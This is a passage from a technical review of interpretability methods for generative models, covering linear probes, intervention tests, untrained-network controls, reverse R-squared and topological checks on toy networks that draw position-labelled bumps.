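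Park and colleagues also took the input-processing part of the network at the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the same model. In runs that eventually succeeded with normal inputs, the combined network could draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. This suggests that the rest of the network could already draw them, and that later training mostly taught the model to connect the input to that ability. Phase B of the bump models could have a similar explanation if the positions turned out to be ordered by where the bumps were drawn.

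A model trained for 2 million steps on celebrity photographs that excluded women with hats did not learn to generate images of women with hats on request. Changing the model's internal representation did produce these images, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps.

The results show that low output accuracy can underestimate what a model is able to generate. But each attribute tested in the main experiment has only two values, so the study doesn't show whether a hidden ability would include an ordered range of sizes or colours. A successful intervention is evidence that the network can produce the correct image, but it depends on a researcher who knows what to add. A user who gives the normal input still gets the wrong image.

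### Reading the two scores together

The two scores can be high or low in four combinations, each of which calls for a different next step.

| Probe's R-squared | Image accuracy | Plausible explanations | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The layer represents position, and the network may use it to place the bump | Change the activations and see whether the bump moves |
| High | Low | Later layers misuse the position, or the probe is only roughly right | Convert R-squared to pixels and look at the failed images |
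| Low | High | The network stores positions as separate cases, along a curve or in another layer | Try a nonlinear probe and other layers |
| Low | Low | The network has learned little, or it has learned to draw bumps but not to follow the label | Fit a probe to the recovered positions |

The probe's score and the image score should be on the same scale. For example, a probe with an R-squared of 0.95 would pass the one-pixel test only about 14% of the time. If 14% of the generated images also passed, the two scores would agree, even though 0.95 looks excellent and 14% looks terrible. Expressing both as a typical error in pixels avoids this confusion.

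Both scores also need to cover the same requests. The score of a probe fitted and tested on familiar positions can't be compared with image accuracy on a missing block. For example, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, predicted a ball's starting position from the activations of three video diffusion models with an R-squared of at least 0.99. They argue that such models encode physics even when the videos they generate break physical laws. But the activations came from running existing videos backwards through the models, while the evidence of bad physics comes from newly generated videos. The models could represent motion well when processing a correct video but badly when generating a new one.

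The method of obtaining activations can cause the opposite mismatch. Esmati and colleagues approximated the path from each video back to noise step by step. With 20 steps, they could reconstruct the video with only a mild loss of quality, but a probe that judged whether its events were physically possible had only 57% accuracy. With 100 steps, its accuracy was 82%. The model was the same, so the low score came from recording activations that the model would not normally have had while generating that video.

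### Moving the activations and measuring the image

An intervention can test whether a network uses the position that a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe predicts a different position, lets the network finish the image, and recovers the bump's position from the pixels. If the bump moves by the same amount as the prediction, the position the probe finds is connected to the position in the image.

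Suppose the probe is x̂ = b₀ + b · h, where h is the list of activations and b the list of weights. The smallest change in h that moves the prediction by Δ pixels is

Δ · b/‖b‖²

With b = (0.3, 0.4) and Δ = 4, this adds (4.8, 6.4) to the activations. If the bump then moves 3 pixels to the right, the response is 3/4, or 0.75. A response near 1 over a range of values of Δ, with no movement in y, would be strong evidence that the network uses this direction to place the bump.

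The probe's weights aren't always the best direction for an intervention. Suppose one output of a layer equals x plus an unrelated quantity n, and a second output equals n. The ideal probe for x subtracts the second output from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Moving the activations along these weights raises the first output and lowers the second, which changes n as well as x. In the network, a change in x affects only the first output, so its direction is (1, 0). A regression of the activations on the label would find this direction, which is often the more natural choice.

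The probe from the first bump study can't provide such a direction because it uses UMAP coordinates, and no fixed direction in the activations corresponds to a UMAP axis. The researcher would need a probe on the full activations or their principal components.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Stable Diffusion. Their probe predicted which pixels belonged to the main object. They moved the predicted outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the new outline. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. They made these changes during the first five of 15 sampling steps because later changes could no longer move the object effectively.

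A separate segmentation model then located the object in the finished image. Chen and colleagues compared the object's outline with the target using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. The median coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original images. A similar intervention on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

The baseline of 0.46 is high because many objects are large and still overlap with their shifted outlines. A square object 326 pixels wide would have a Dice coefficient of 0.46 after moving 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically. If its shape stayed the same, a score of 0.69 would mean it was still about 55 pixels from the target along each axis. By this rough estimate, a typical object moved about half as far as intended, although changes in shape and segmentation errors could also have lowered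 the score. The representation clearly affects the object's position but probably doesn't determine it alone.

The test has since worked in video models. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for the direction in which a ball rolls, using Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They chose seeds for which the ball normally rolled left, then pushed the activations in the probe's rightward direction during the early, noisy part of generation. A push of 20% rotates each activation vector 20% of the way towards the probe's direction, which is 18 degrees if the two start at right angles.

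The rightward push reversed the ball's direction in all three models, more often than a text prompt stating that the ball rolls right. The prompt worked for 30% of seeds in Wan, 1.7% in CogVideoX and 4% in Open-Sora. As a control, Kneifl and colleagues pushed leftward, and no ball changed to rolling right. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a stricter control, because it would show how often any disturbance reverses the ball. The outcome was only left or right, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger push produces a proportionally larger change in angle.

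A probe can predict a quantity accurately without providing a way to steer the model. Kneifl and colleagues had to average activations over many locations in the video to make their probes for other quantities accurate. Adding the resulting direction equally at every location did not steer the models. Averaging removes the information about where each change belongs, which is necessary for steering but not for prediction.

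The strongest negative result comes from *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026), which studies the direction from which a camera views two balls. The centres of the balls stay at the same pixels in every image, so the direction can only be inferred from features such as perspective, shading and shadows. In the text-to-image model PixArt-α, a linear probe predicted the direction to within about 5 degrees in scenes it had not been fitted on.

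Ding first tested whether later layers depend on the representation. At one layer, the viewing direction corresponds to a plane in the activations. Replacing the coordinates on this plane with their average raised the error of a probe at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees. Doing the same to six other directions in the activations, which together had at least as much variance, raised it only to 9 degrees. The model therefore passes on the viewing direction through this plane. Some of the information also survives elsewhere, since the error at the last layer was only 13 degrees.

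Ding then set the plane's coordinates to the values for a view rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, at 11 consecutive layers and at every step of generation. The view in the finished image moved by at most 7 degrees, while the balls' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground changed. This result is based on only eight of 16 images, because the method for recreating existing images did not work well on the rest.

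In a second attempt, Ding adjusted the image during generation to bring the probe's prediction closer to the requested view. The prediction moved towards the target, but the balls mostly just changed colour. They cover 5% of the image representation but received 42% of the adjustment, because the probe reads only the activations at the balls. Rotating the view would also require coordinated changes to the floor, the background and the shadows. So this representation of the viewing direction is accurate and affects later layers, but it doesn't control the view.

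The probe can't be used to judge whether an intervention worked, because its prediction must change when the activations move along its own weights. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes a test that relies on the probe in this way, in a model that processes images and text. The researchers shifted an object's activations along the probe's direction for one spatial coordinate, and the probe's prediction moved the expected way 90% of the time. A shift of the same length in an unrelated direction had almost no effect. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the model uses the representation, but if the probe reads the same layer that was shifted, much of the shift can reach it without any later computation by the model. A better test would be to ask the model where the object is and see whether its answer changes.

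The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best place to intervene. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of a video model at a time and measured how much less physically plausible the results became. In the Wan model, noise in blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effects, while the probe was most accurate at block 22. Early blocks may establish the motion, and later ones may put it into a form that is easier for a probe to read. However, the plausibility measure was also based on probes, so it isn't an independent check on the videos.

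*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a way to specify an object's location directly. The method breaks the activations down into features that correspond to concepts. To place an object in one quarter of the image, it strengthens the object's features there and sets them to zero everywhere else. A researcher can then check the finished image for the object without using a probe.

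In the bump models, an intervention would take little compute and the result would be easy to measure, but the label could interfere. Each of the six blocks receives the requested position directly, so a change at layer 4 would conflict with the original label in the later blocks. A weak response might only mean that those blocks had restored the old position. To check this, the researcher could replace the label in the later blocks with a neutral value, such as the average of the label codes, and repeat the test. Because the networks were not trained with such a value, the researcher would first need to confirm that they still draw a single bump in the right place when the activations are unchanged.

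## Why a high R-squared can occur without learned structure

Every block of the bump networks receives the position label as input, which complicates both the probe and interventions. A probe that predicts x and y from layer 4 may only be recovering these two input numbers, which would be possible even if the network were untrained.

### When the label passes straight through

In a typical conditional U-Net, each block multiplies the encoded label by a weight matrix and adds the result to its activations. Before training, the weights are random, so the block adds a random mixture of the sines and cosines that encode the position. A linear probe can usually recover the sines and cosines from this mixture if the mixture contains at least as many numbers as the encoding.

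Even a small part of the encoding is enough for a high R-squared. If a single sine and cosine pair covers a quarter of a circle as the position goes from 0 to 32, a linear probe on that pair has an R-squared of 0.9992, or a typical error of about a quarter of a pixel. A probe on all the activations of an untrained network could therefore be almost perfect, even though the network can't generate a bump.

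Liang and colleagues don't report a test of this possibility in either bump study. The first study includes no score for an untrained network. In the follow-up, they plotted the principal components of layer 4 from epoch 0 onwards but didn't fit a probe to them.

The best evidence against a simple pass-through is phase A, the early part of training, when the UMAP embedding had no particular structure. If the label had dominated layer 4 from the start, the embedding should have been orderly then too. However, the score could still rise later because training strengthens the label's effect on the activations. A network has to use the label to reduce its loss, so the weights on the label probably grow, and the encoded positions, which were already in order, would stand out more from the noise.

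Training a second network on scrambled labels would help separate these explanations. Each bump position would be given the label of another, randomly chosen position, so the label (3, 7) might always go with a bump at (20, 12). The task would be harder, but a network could still learn it by memorizing each case. If layer 4 arranged the positions by label, the order would come from the input, whereas an arrangement by where the bumps appear would have been learned from the images.

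In the 2025 decoder experiments, the probe's R-squared fell only gradually even though the images were wrong, which fits the pass-through argument well. Liang and colleagues gave those networks only x and y, so the high scores in the early layers show only that these layers still retained the input, not that the networks had learned how to use it.

### How far dimension reduction helps

Compressing the activations to three coordinates makes a misleadingly high R-squared somewhat less likely, because the random noise in the image can dominate those coordinates and leave out a weak position signal. A moderately strong signal could still remain after compression.

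Suppose a layer has 8,192 activations with a variance of 1 each, and the label accounts for 10% of the total variance, or about 819. The label's contribution is a mixture of a few sines and cosines, so it might occupy only ten directions, with a variance of about 82 in each. If the noise is independent in every activation, its variance is 0.9 in each direction. With 500 images, the measured variance in some noise directions can reach about 23 by chance. PCA would therefore rank all ten label directions above the noise.

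UMAP would probably recover the label too. In so many dimensions, the noise adds nearly the same distance between every pair of images, and UMAP subtracts the distance that all of an image's neighbours share. An image's nearest neighbours would mostly have similar labels, so the embedding could show an orderly sheet of positions. Noise in a real convolutional network is less evenly spread, which would change the exact threshold, but a good fit on three UMAP coordinates still doesn't rule out a pass-through.

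The activations can also carry position information directly from the input image. In the follow-up, Liang and colleagues recorded activations at the last step of generation, when the network's input is an almost finished picture. The bump's position can be calculated as the darkness-weighted average of the pixel positions, which is a linear function of the pixel values as long as the whole bump is visible. A linear probe can therefore recover the position even if the network has not learned to represent it.

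### Control networks and input baselines

The usual check is to repeat the probing on a control network, which has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights, and compare the scores. Chen and colleagues ran this check on Stable Diffusion. For the outline of the main object, probes on the trained network had an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 at the last step, while the best probe on the randomised network reached 0.30. For depth, the errors were 0.47 on the trained network and 0.95 on the randomised one.

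These gaps are convincing, partly because a text prompt doesn't contain the outline or the depth map. Both could still have come from the image itself, so Chen and colleagues also probed the separate network that turns Stable Diffusion's compressed image into pixels. At step 5 of 15, when the image was still very noisy, probes recovered the outline with a Dice coefficient of 0.15 from that network and 0.84 from the diffusion network. By the last step, the coefficients were 0.71 and 0.85. Much of the outline was readable from the image itself late in generation, so the early steps provide the stronger evidence.

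A network with randomised weights can't remove noise, so if it runs the whole generation, its activations come from noise while the trained network's come from a picture. Giving both networks the same partly denoised images is fairer because it separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the input.

A researcher can also fit the same probe directly to the input. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) does this for a robot-control model, comparing probes on the model's activations with probes on its input embeddings. It also runs permutation tests, which shuffle the targets many times to see how often chance produces an equally good fit. Every linear probe with an R-squared above zero passed at the 1% level. The comparison with the embeddings is more useful, because passing a permutation test shows only that the activations and the targets are related, which would also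 be true if the information came straight from the input.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies models that generate molecules and includes a baseline that uses no such model. The baseline runs the same probe on standard chemical descriptors of each molecule, such as counts of its parts. If a target is identical to one of the descriptors, the study removes that descriptor first, since otherwise the baseline would be given the value it has to predict.

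For the bump networks, the equivalent baseline is a probe on the encoded label. Its R-squared is close to 1 because the encoding contains the position. No trained network can do noticeably better, so a forward R-squared on all the activations is almost no evidence of learning in this task. Any evidence has to come from how the activations arrange the positions.

### Control tasks for flexible probes

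Even if the input doesn't explain a high R-squared, the probe might. A flexible probe can learn the task from its own training examples, using the activations only to tell those examples apart. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses as its main example a probe that reads each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. These tags contain no grammatical information, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

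| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes do equally well on the real tags, but the larger neural network could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising words. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, slightly lowered the larger network's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the network to ten hidden units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. The linear probe was more selective than either neural network, but its 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it can also memorise a lot.

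The method needs some changes for continuous labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets at random, repeats this ten times and averages the probe's error. It then computes

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

For a bump probe with an R-squared of 0.95 and normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is 1.65 pixels. Guessing the centre of the canvas gives an average error of 8 pixels, so if the control probe does no better than that, the error reduction is 0.79.

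The flexibility of the probe is not a serious concern in the first bump study, because the regression uses only three coordinates. It becomes a serious concern when a probe uses thousands of activations. A control task with shuffled labels can test for this, but if the test positions are new, no probe can predict their labels, and the control score will be near zero however much the probe can memorise. The control task should instead give each position a fixed wrong label and include images of that position, generated from different noise, in both the training and test sets.

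A good control task also leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether a transplanted hidden state will help a language model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's place in the chain. The study therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same place. All 50 main probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. A probe for a ball's position in a video would need a similar control if the ball always moved from left to right, because the frame number would predict much of its position.

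### Problems with selectivity

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity gave an implausible result. The paper tests a method that identifies parts of speech by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method was about 94% accurate on the real tags and 74% on random ones. That gap of about 20 points made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

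The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the representation can also make them easy to learn. If a network stores each of ten positions along a line as its own pattern, at right angles to the others, a linear probe can assign any value to any position. Its R-squared is then 1 for both real and scrambled labels. If the ten patterns lie on a straight line, R-squared is still 1 for the real labels but averages only 0.11 for scrambled ones. The probe is linear in both cases, so the difference in selectivity comes entirely from the representation. In the bump task, low selectivity might therefore indicate that the network stores positions as unrelated cases.

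High selectivity doesn't show that training produced the structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as an indication that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But an untrained bump network that passes its label through would also be selective, because a probe can easily read the real positions from the encoding but not scrambled ones.

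Hewitt and Liang also tested a partly untrained language model, in which a network with random weights combined ELMo's representations of single words. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this model, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the partly untrained model and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, but 20.6 is still not low. A study therefore needs control tasks to measure what the probe can memorise, as well as control networks to measure what is available without training.

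### Random features

A sufficiently wide network can make a label linearly readable without training, even if it never receives the label. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, base this argument on random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions with randomly chosen parameters. An example is cos(w · z + b), where z is the input and w and b are the parameters.

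Many smooth functions can be written as a weighted average over infinitely many of these features. A layer with d random features contains a sample of d of them, so a weighted sum of its activations approximates the function much as a poll approximates the opinion of a population. The expected squared error is at most

kK²B²/d

where k is the number of labels and K is the largest size a feature can have. B measures how large the weights in the average need to be, and is bigger for labels that are harder to build from these features. Doubling the width of the layer halves the bound. With enough features, the forward R-squared approaches 1 for any label that is smooth enough in this sense, whether or not the network has any use for it.

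The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary networks are wide enough for this to matter, so Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation. They drew two labels at random between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 random cosines and fed these into a two-layer network. In one version the weights stayed random, and the forward R-squared was close to 1 by a width of about 100.

This simulation resembles the bump networks, which also encode x and y as fixed sines and cosines, to which an untrained block applies random weights. The main difference is that in the bump networks, a noisy image also affects the activations.

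### Reverse R-squared and its ceiling

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the regression in the other direction as well. Reverse R-squared is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the label accounts for:

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for image i, ĥᵢ is the prediction of hᵢ from the label, and h̄ is the average of the hᵢ. In the four-position example used for PCA, the total sum of squares over both outputs is 48, and a linear function of position accounts for 40, so reverse R-squared is 40/48, or about 0.83.

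Forward and reverse R-squared can differ greatly. Suppose two of a layer's 100 outputs equal x and y, rescaled to a variance of 1, and the other 98 vary independently with the same variance. A probe can predict position perfectly from the first two outputs alone, so forward R-squared is 1. Reverse R-squared is only 0.02, because position accounts for 2% of the total variance in the layer's outputs.

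Even a perfectly linear code for position can't account for more variance than the layer's largest directions contain. With r independent labels, the ceiling is

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λ are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. In the four-position example, C is 13.33/16, or 0.83. The reverse score reaches this ceiling exactly because position lies along the first component.

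The simulation compares the random network with two networks that Kutluozen and colleagues trained to make the labels linearly readable. One of these was trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All three were 1,024 units wide.

| Network | Forward R-squared | Reverse R-squared | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
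| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |

Weight decay probably matters because it penalizes the large weights needed to read labels from directions with little variance. If the activations along a direction have a standard deviation of 0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover a label with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is 100 times as large as for a direction with a standard deviation of 1. The solution with the smallest penalty makes the labels the main source of variation in the activations. Without weight decay, the network was just as accurate, but training favored this solution less.

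Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the reverse score both on its own and as a share of the ceiling. The share alone isn't enough, because the random network in the simulation reaches roughly 80% of its ceiling. Its reverse score is low mostly because its variance is spread over hundreds of directions, which also lowers the ceiling.

### A helix has a low reverse score

Reverse R-squared can also be low when the representation is perfectly orderly. Suppose a layer has three outputs, and places an object at position t at the point

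(cos t, sin t, 0.01t)

with t running from 0 to 4π. The positions form a helix with two turns, like a spring that is almost completely flattened. Every position has its own point, and neighbouring positions are next to each other along the curve. Multiplying the third output by 100 gives t exactly, so forward R-squared is 1.

For the reverse score, the steps are:

1. The variance of t is (4π)²/12, or 13.16.
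2. The cosine and sine have a variance of 0.5 each, and the third output has 0.0013, for a total of 1.0013.
3. The covariance between t and the cosine is 0, so t accounts for none of the cosine's variance.
4. The covariance between t and the sine is −1, so t accounts for 1/13.16, or 0.076, of the sine's 0.5.
5. The third output is proportional to t, so t accounts for all 0.0013 of it.

The helix's reverse R-squared is therefore 0.077/1.0013, or about 0.08, which is about 15% of the 0.50 ceiling. By this test, the helix looks worse than the random network in the simulation.

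The perfect forward score is also fragile. Adding random noise to each output with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5% of the helix's radius, would lower forward R-squared from 1 to about 0.41. The height separating the two turns is only 0.06, so the noise would often hide it. PCA with two components would have a similar effect, because it would drop almost all of the height and leave a double circle.

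Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure linear structure, so a network that encodes a label faithfully along a curved manifold also gets a low score. A low reverse score can therefore rule out a representation whose main directions are linear in the label, but not an ordered manifold.

In the bump task with σ = 1, the images themselves have a reverse R-squared of only about 0.04, although a linear probe on their pixels is almost perfect. Each pixel is dark only when the bump is close to it, so its brightness doesn't rise or fall steadily as the bump moves across the canvas. A layer that contained an exact copy of the image would have the same low score.

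One remedy is to predict the activations from curved functions of the label as well as the label itself. For the helix, regressing the three outputs on t, cos t and sin t raises reverse R-squared from 0.08 to 1. A similar rise in a real layer would mean that most of its variance depends on position in some way, while a score that stayed low would mean the layer mostly represents something else, such as the starting noise. This version can't detect learning either, because random functions of the label would also score well. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest identifying curved codes with a nonlinear form of PCA or by estimating the manifold's dimension.

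### Tests on trained image encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied their tests to existing image encoders, which are vision models that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The results therefore don't directly apply to generators. The encoders aren't given the label, but the image they receive already shows it.

The main model is DINOv3, which learned from images without human labels. The test images are 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene has four people and two animals, whose 12 position coordinates are the labels. For the model's 768-number summary of each image, the average forward R-squared was 0.88. The reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In the underwater style, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

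Using the same ridge penalty for a trained model and a random network can make the control unfair. With the trained model's penalty, the random network's forward score was 0.33. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, it was 0.66, while the trained model's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random network's activations vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty penalizes larger weights more heavily.

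Training made the biggest difference for small objects. In the fixed-penalty comparison, the trained network's forward scores were 0.89 for the people and 0.87 for the animals, while the random network's were 0.41 and 0.17. In another set of images, each showing one large cartoon face, the random network predicted the face's position and size as well as the trained one, with R-squared above 0.85, but failed to predict the shape of the eyes and mouth. A single bump on a white background seems more like the large face than the small animals, so a control network might do quite well on it.

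An untrained network can even score higher than the same network after training. On the cartoon scenes, ResNet-50, an older convolutional model, had a forward R-squared of 0.93 after training and 0.95 with random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because one of its normalisation steps behaves differently before training.

A more accurate probe doesn't mean the label is more prominent. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward R-squared rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17, probably because the larger models represent more things besides position.

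The reverse test also gives false positives. On 3D Shapes, a standard set of simple rendered objects, the trained DINOv3 model and its random versions had the same forward score of 0.96, but the reverse score was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the random ones. Raw pixels had a reverse score of 0.84, because colour and size account for most of the differences between such simple pictures. A random network that mostly preserves its input can therefore have a high reverse score without having learned anything. The comparison also depended on how labels were encoded. With a plain sequence for circular quantities instead of a sine and cosine, the trained model scored slightly higher than the random ones.

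### Spectral concentration

Reverse R-squared gives more weight to directions with more variance. Spectral concentration looks only at the largest directions and counts them equally. With r independent labels,

spectral concentration = (R₁² + … + Rᵣ²)/r

where Rⱼ² is the share of the jth principal component's variance that a linear function of the labels accounts for. For a bump network, r is 2, so the test asks whether the first two components are mostly linear functions of x and y.

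Suppose x and y each account for one direction with a variance of 1, and 98 unrelated directions each have a variance of 0.5. Reverse R-squared is then 2/51, or about 0.04, but spectral concentration is 1 because the two directions with the largest variance are exactly those of x and y.

On the cartoon scenes, spectral concentration was 0.26 for DINOv3 and 0.03 for the random version. In the underwater style, the trained model's first 17 components contained 90% of the variance that the labels could predict, while the random networks needed 55 to 59. The simulation was less clear-cut because the random network's spectral concentration rose with its width, from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024. A fairly high value is therefore possible without training.

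### Transfer between drawing styles

The third test fits a probe on one drawing style and applies it to the other. The probe should fail if it relies on details of the first style, and still work if the model represents position the same way in both.

Kutluozen and colleagues report correlations for this test because the activations have different scales in the two styles. Without a correction for scale, DINOv3's R-squared was as low as −58.8. They averaged the model's activations over the parts of each image.

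| | Same style | Other style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The gap between the two networks is about 0.4 in both columns, and Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest sign of real structure. The drop within each row deserves as much attention. Squaring the trained model's correlations gives 0.83 and 0.42, so the probe lost roughly half of the variance it could predict in one style when it was applied to the other. When they rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's images, R-squared for the 768-number summary was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for random weights.

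The test also doesn't separate every trained model from its control. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the correlation in the other style was 0.34 after training and 0.31 with random weights.

For the bump networks, a researcher could train a network on both bumps and crossed stripes, then fit the probe on bumps and test it on crossed stripes. A probe that only reads back the label passed through from the input would still transfer very well, because the network receives the same encoded x and y whichever kind of image it draws. The researcher would have to run the same transfer test on an untrained network to find out how much of the score this explains.

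### Which controls to report

Kutluozen and colleagues recommend that studies report reverse R-squared with its ceiling, the location of the label's variance among the principal components, and transfer between conditions. For a conditional generator, the list should be longer:

- **Untrained networks.** Report scores for at least five sets of random weights, using the same layer, images and dimension reduction as for the trained network. If the probe has a ridge penalty, choose it separately for each network.
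- **Input baselines.** Fit the same probe to the encoded label and to the noisy image that enters the network at that step.
- **Scrambled labels.** Give each position a fixed wrong label, and use images of the same positions for fitting and testing. This matters most for nonlinear probes and probes on thousands of activations.
- **Reverse scores.** Report them for the full layer, before UMAP, with both the plain label and curved functions of it. Include the raw images as a baseline.
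- **A second drawing style.** Report the result before and after rescaling the predictions, and repeat the test on an untrained network.

Tests on held-out label values and interventions are still necessary, because an untrained network may pass several of the other tests even though it can't generate correct images. For the existing bump studies, the most useful first step would be to add a score at training step 0, which would require 500 images from an untrained network, the same UMAP settings and two small regressions. If R-squared were already 0.9, the later rise to nearly 1 would mean little. If it were close to zero, a simple pass-through at the start could not explain the final score.

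## Testing whether the learned positions form a continuous manifold

A linear probe can have an R-squared of 1 on a layer that stores positions as an unordered list. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that ordered quantities such as bracket depth and table row were linearly readable in every model and task. The shape of the activations varied, with bracket depth lying mostly along one principal component and table rows needing up to four. Researchers have to examine the shape directly or test positions absent from the data to find out whether a layer represents positions as a continuous range.

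### One unit for each position

Suppose a layer has 32 outputs and an object can be at positions 1 to 32 along a line. At each position, only the output with the same number is active, with a value of 1. All the patterns are equally far apart, so the layer contains no order. But a probe that gives each output a weight equal to its number predicts every position exactly.

Now leave out positions 13 to 19 and fit the probe to the other 25. Outputs 13 to 19 are always 0 in the remaining data, so any weights on them fit equally well. The usual choice is the minimum-norm probe, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting the intercept b₀. A ridge probe approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero. Its predictions follow in three steps:

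1. For each remaining position i, the prediction b₀ + wᵢ has to equal i, so wᵢ = i − b₀.
2. The sum of (i − b₀)² is smallest when b₀ is the average of the remaining positions, which is 416/25 = 16.64.
3. The weights on outputs 13 to 19 stay at 0, so the probe predicts 16.64 for all seven missing positions.

The total sum of squares for these seven positions is 28 and the residual sum of squares is 30.87, so R-squared is −0.10. If the layer had placed the 32 positions evenly along a straight line, the probe would have predicted the missing ones exactly.

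Many codes lie between these extremes. Suppose each pattern has length 1, and the dot product of two patterns is 1/2 for neighbours and halves with each further step. With positions 13 to 19 missing, the minimum-norm probe predicts 14.3, 15.5, 16.1, 16.5, 16.9, 17.4 and 18.3. These predictions are in the right order but too close to the middle.

| Code | R-squared, all positions in the fit | R-squared, each position left out in turn | R-squared, positions 13 to 19 left out |
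| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate patterns | 1 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Overlapping patterns | 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving out one position at a time is a lenient test for overlapping patterns, because the neighbours on both sides are still there. The test becomes stricter as more adjacent positions are left out. With positions 9 to 23 missing, R-squared for the overlapping patterns falls to 0.51.

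The probe in the first bump study used only three UMAP coordinates, so it couldn't give each position its own weight. But UMAP can build an orderly sheet from local overlap alone, so a high R-squared on those coordinates is ambiguous in much the same way.

### Wrapping the canvas into a torus

In the follow-up, Liang and colleagues examined the shape of the activations to find out whether the network represents x and y separately. This is hard to tell on the ordinary canvas, because separate lines for x and y combine into a flat sheet, which is also the shape of a joint map of all positions.

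They therefore joined opposite edges of the canvas, so that a bump leaving on the right comes back in on the left, and likewise for top and bottom. Each coordinate now runs around a circle, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. With θ = 2πx/32 and φ = 2πy/32, a layer could place the positions on an ordinary torus in three dimensions, such as

((2 + cos φ) cos θ, (2 + cos φ) sin θ, sin φ)

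or on a Clifford torus in four dimensions:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

On the Clifford torus, x affects only the first two outputs and y only the last two, so the representation is factorized. On the ordinary torus, the effect of x depends on y, because the circle that x traces has radius 3 when φ = 0 and radius 1 when φ = π.

Before comparing the two, Liang and colleagues checked that the activations formed a torus. They used persistent homology, which links all points closer together than some distance, counts the resulting connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, and repeats this as the distance grows. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the shape, while brief ones are more likely to be accidents of sampling. A torus has one piece, two loops (one for each direction around it) and one cavity. The activations had these features, but both kinds of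 torus have them, so this step doesn't show whether the code is factorized.

Finding a torus also doesn't show that the code is continuous. For 32 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a linking distance of 0.20 and disappears at 1.76. If the overlapping patterns from the table are arranged in a ring, their loop appears at 1.00 and disappears at 1.41. If the patterns are completely separate, all the points link up at the same distance and no loop forms. A torus therefore rules out an unordered list, but not a code in which only close neighbours overlap.

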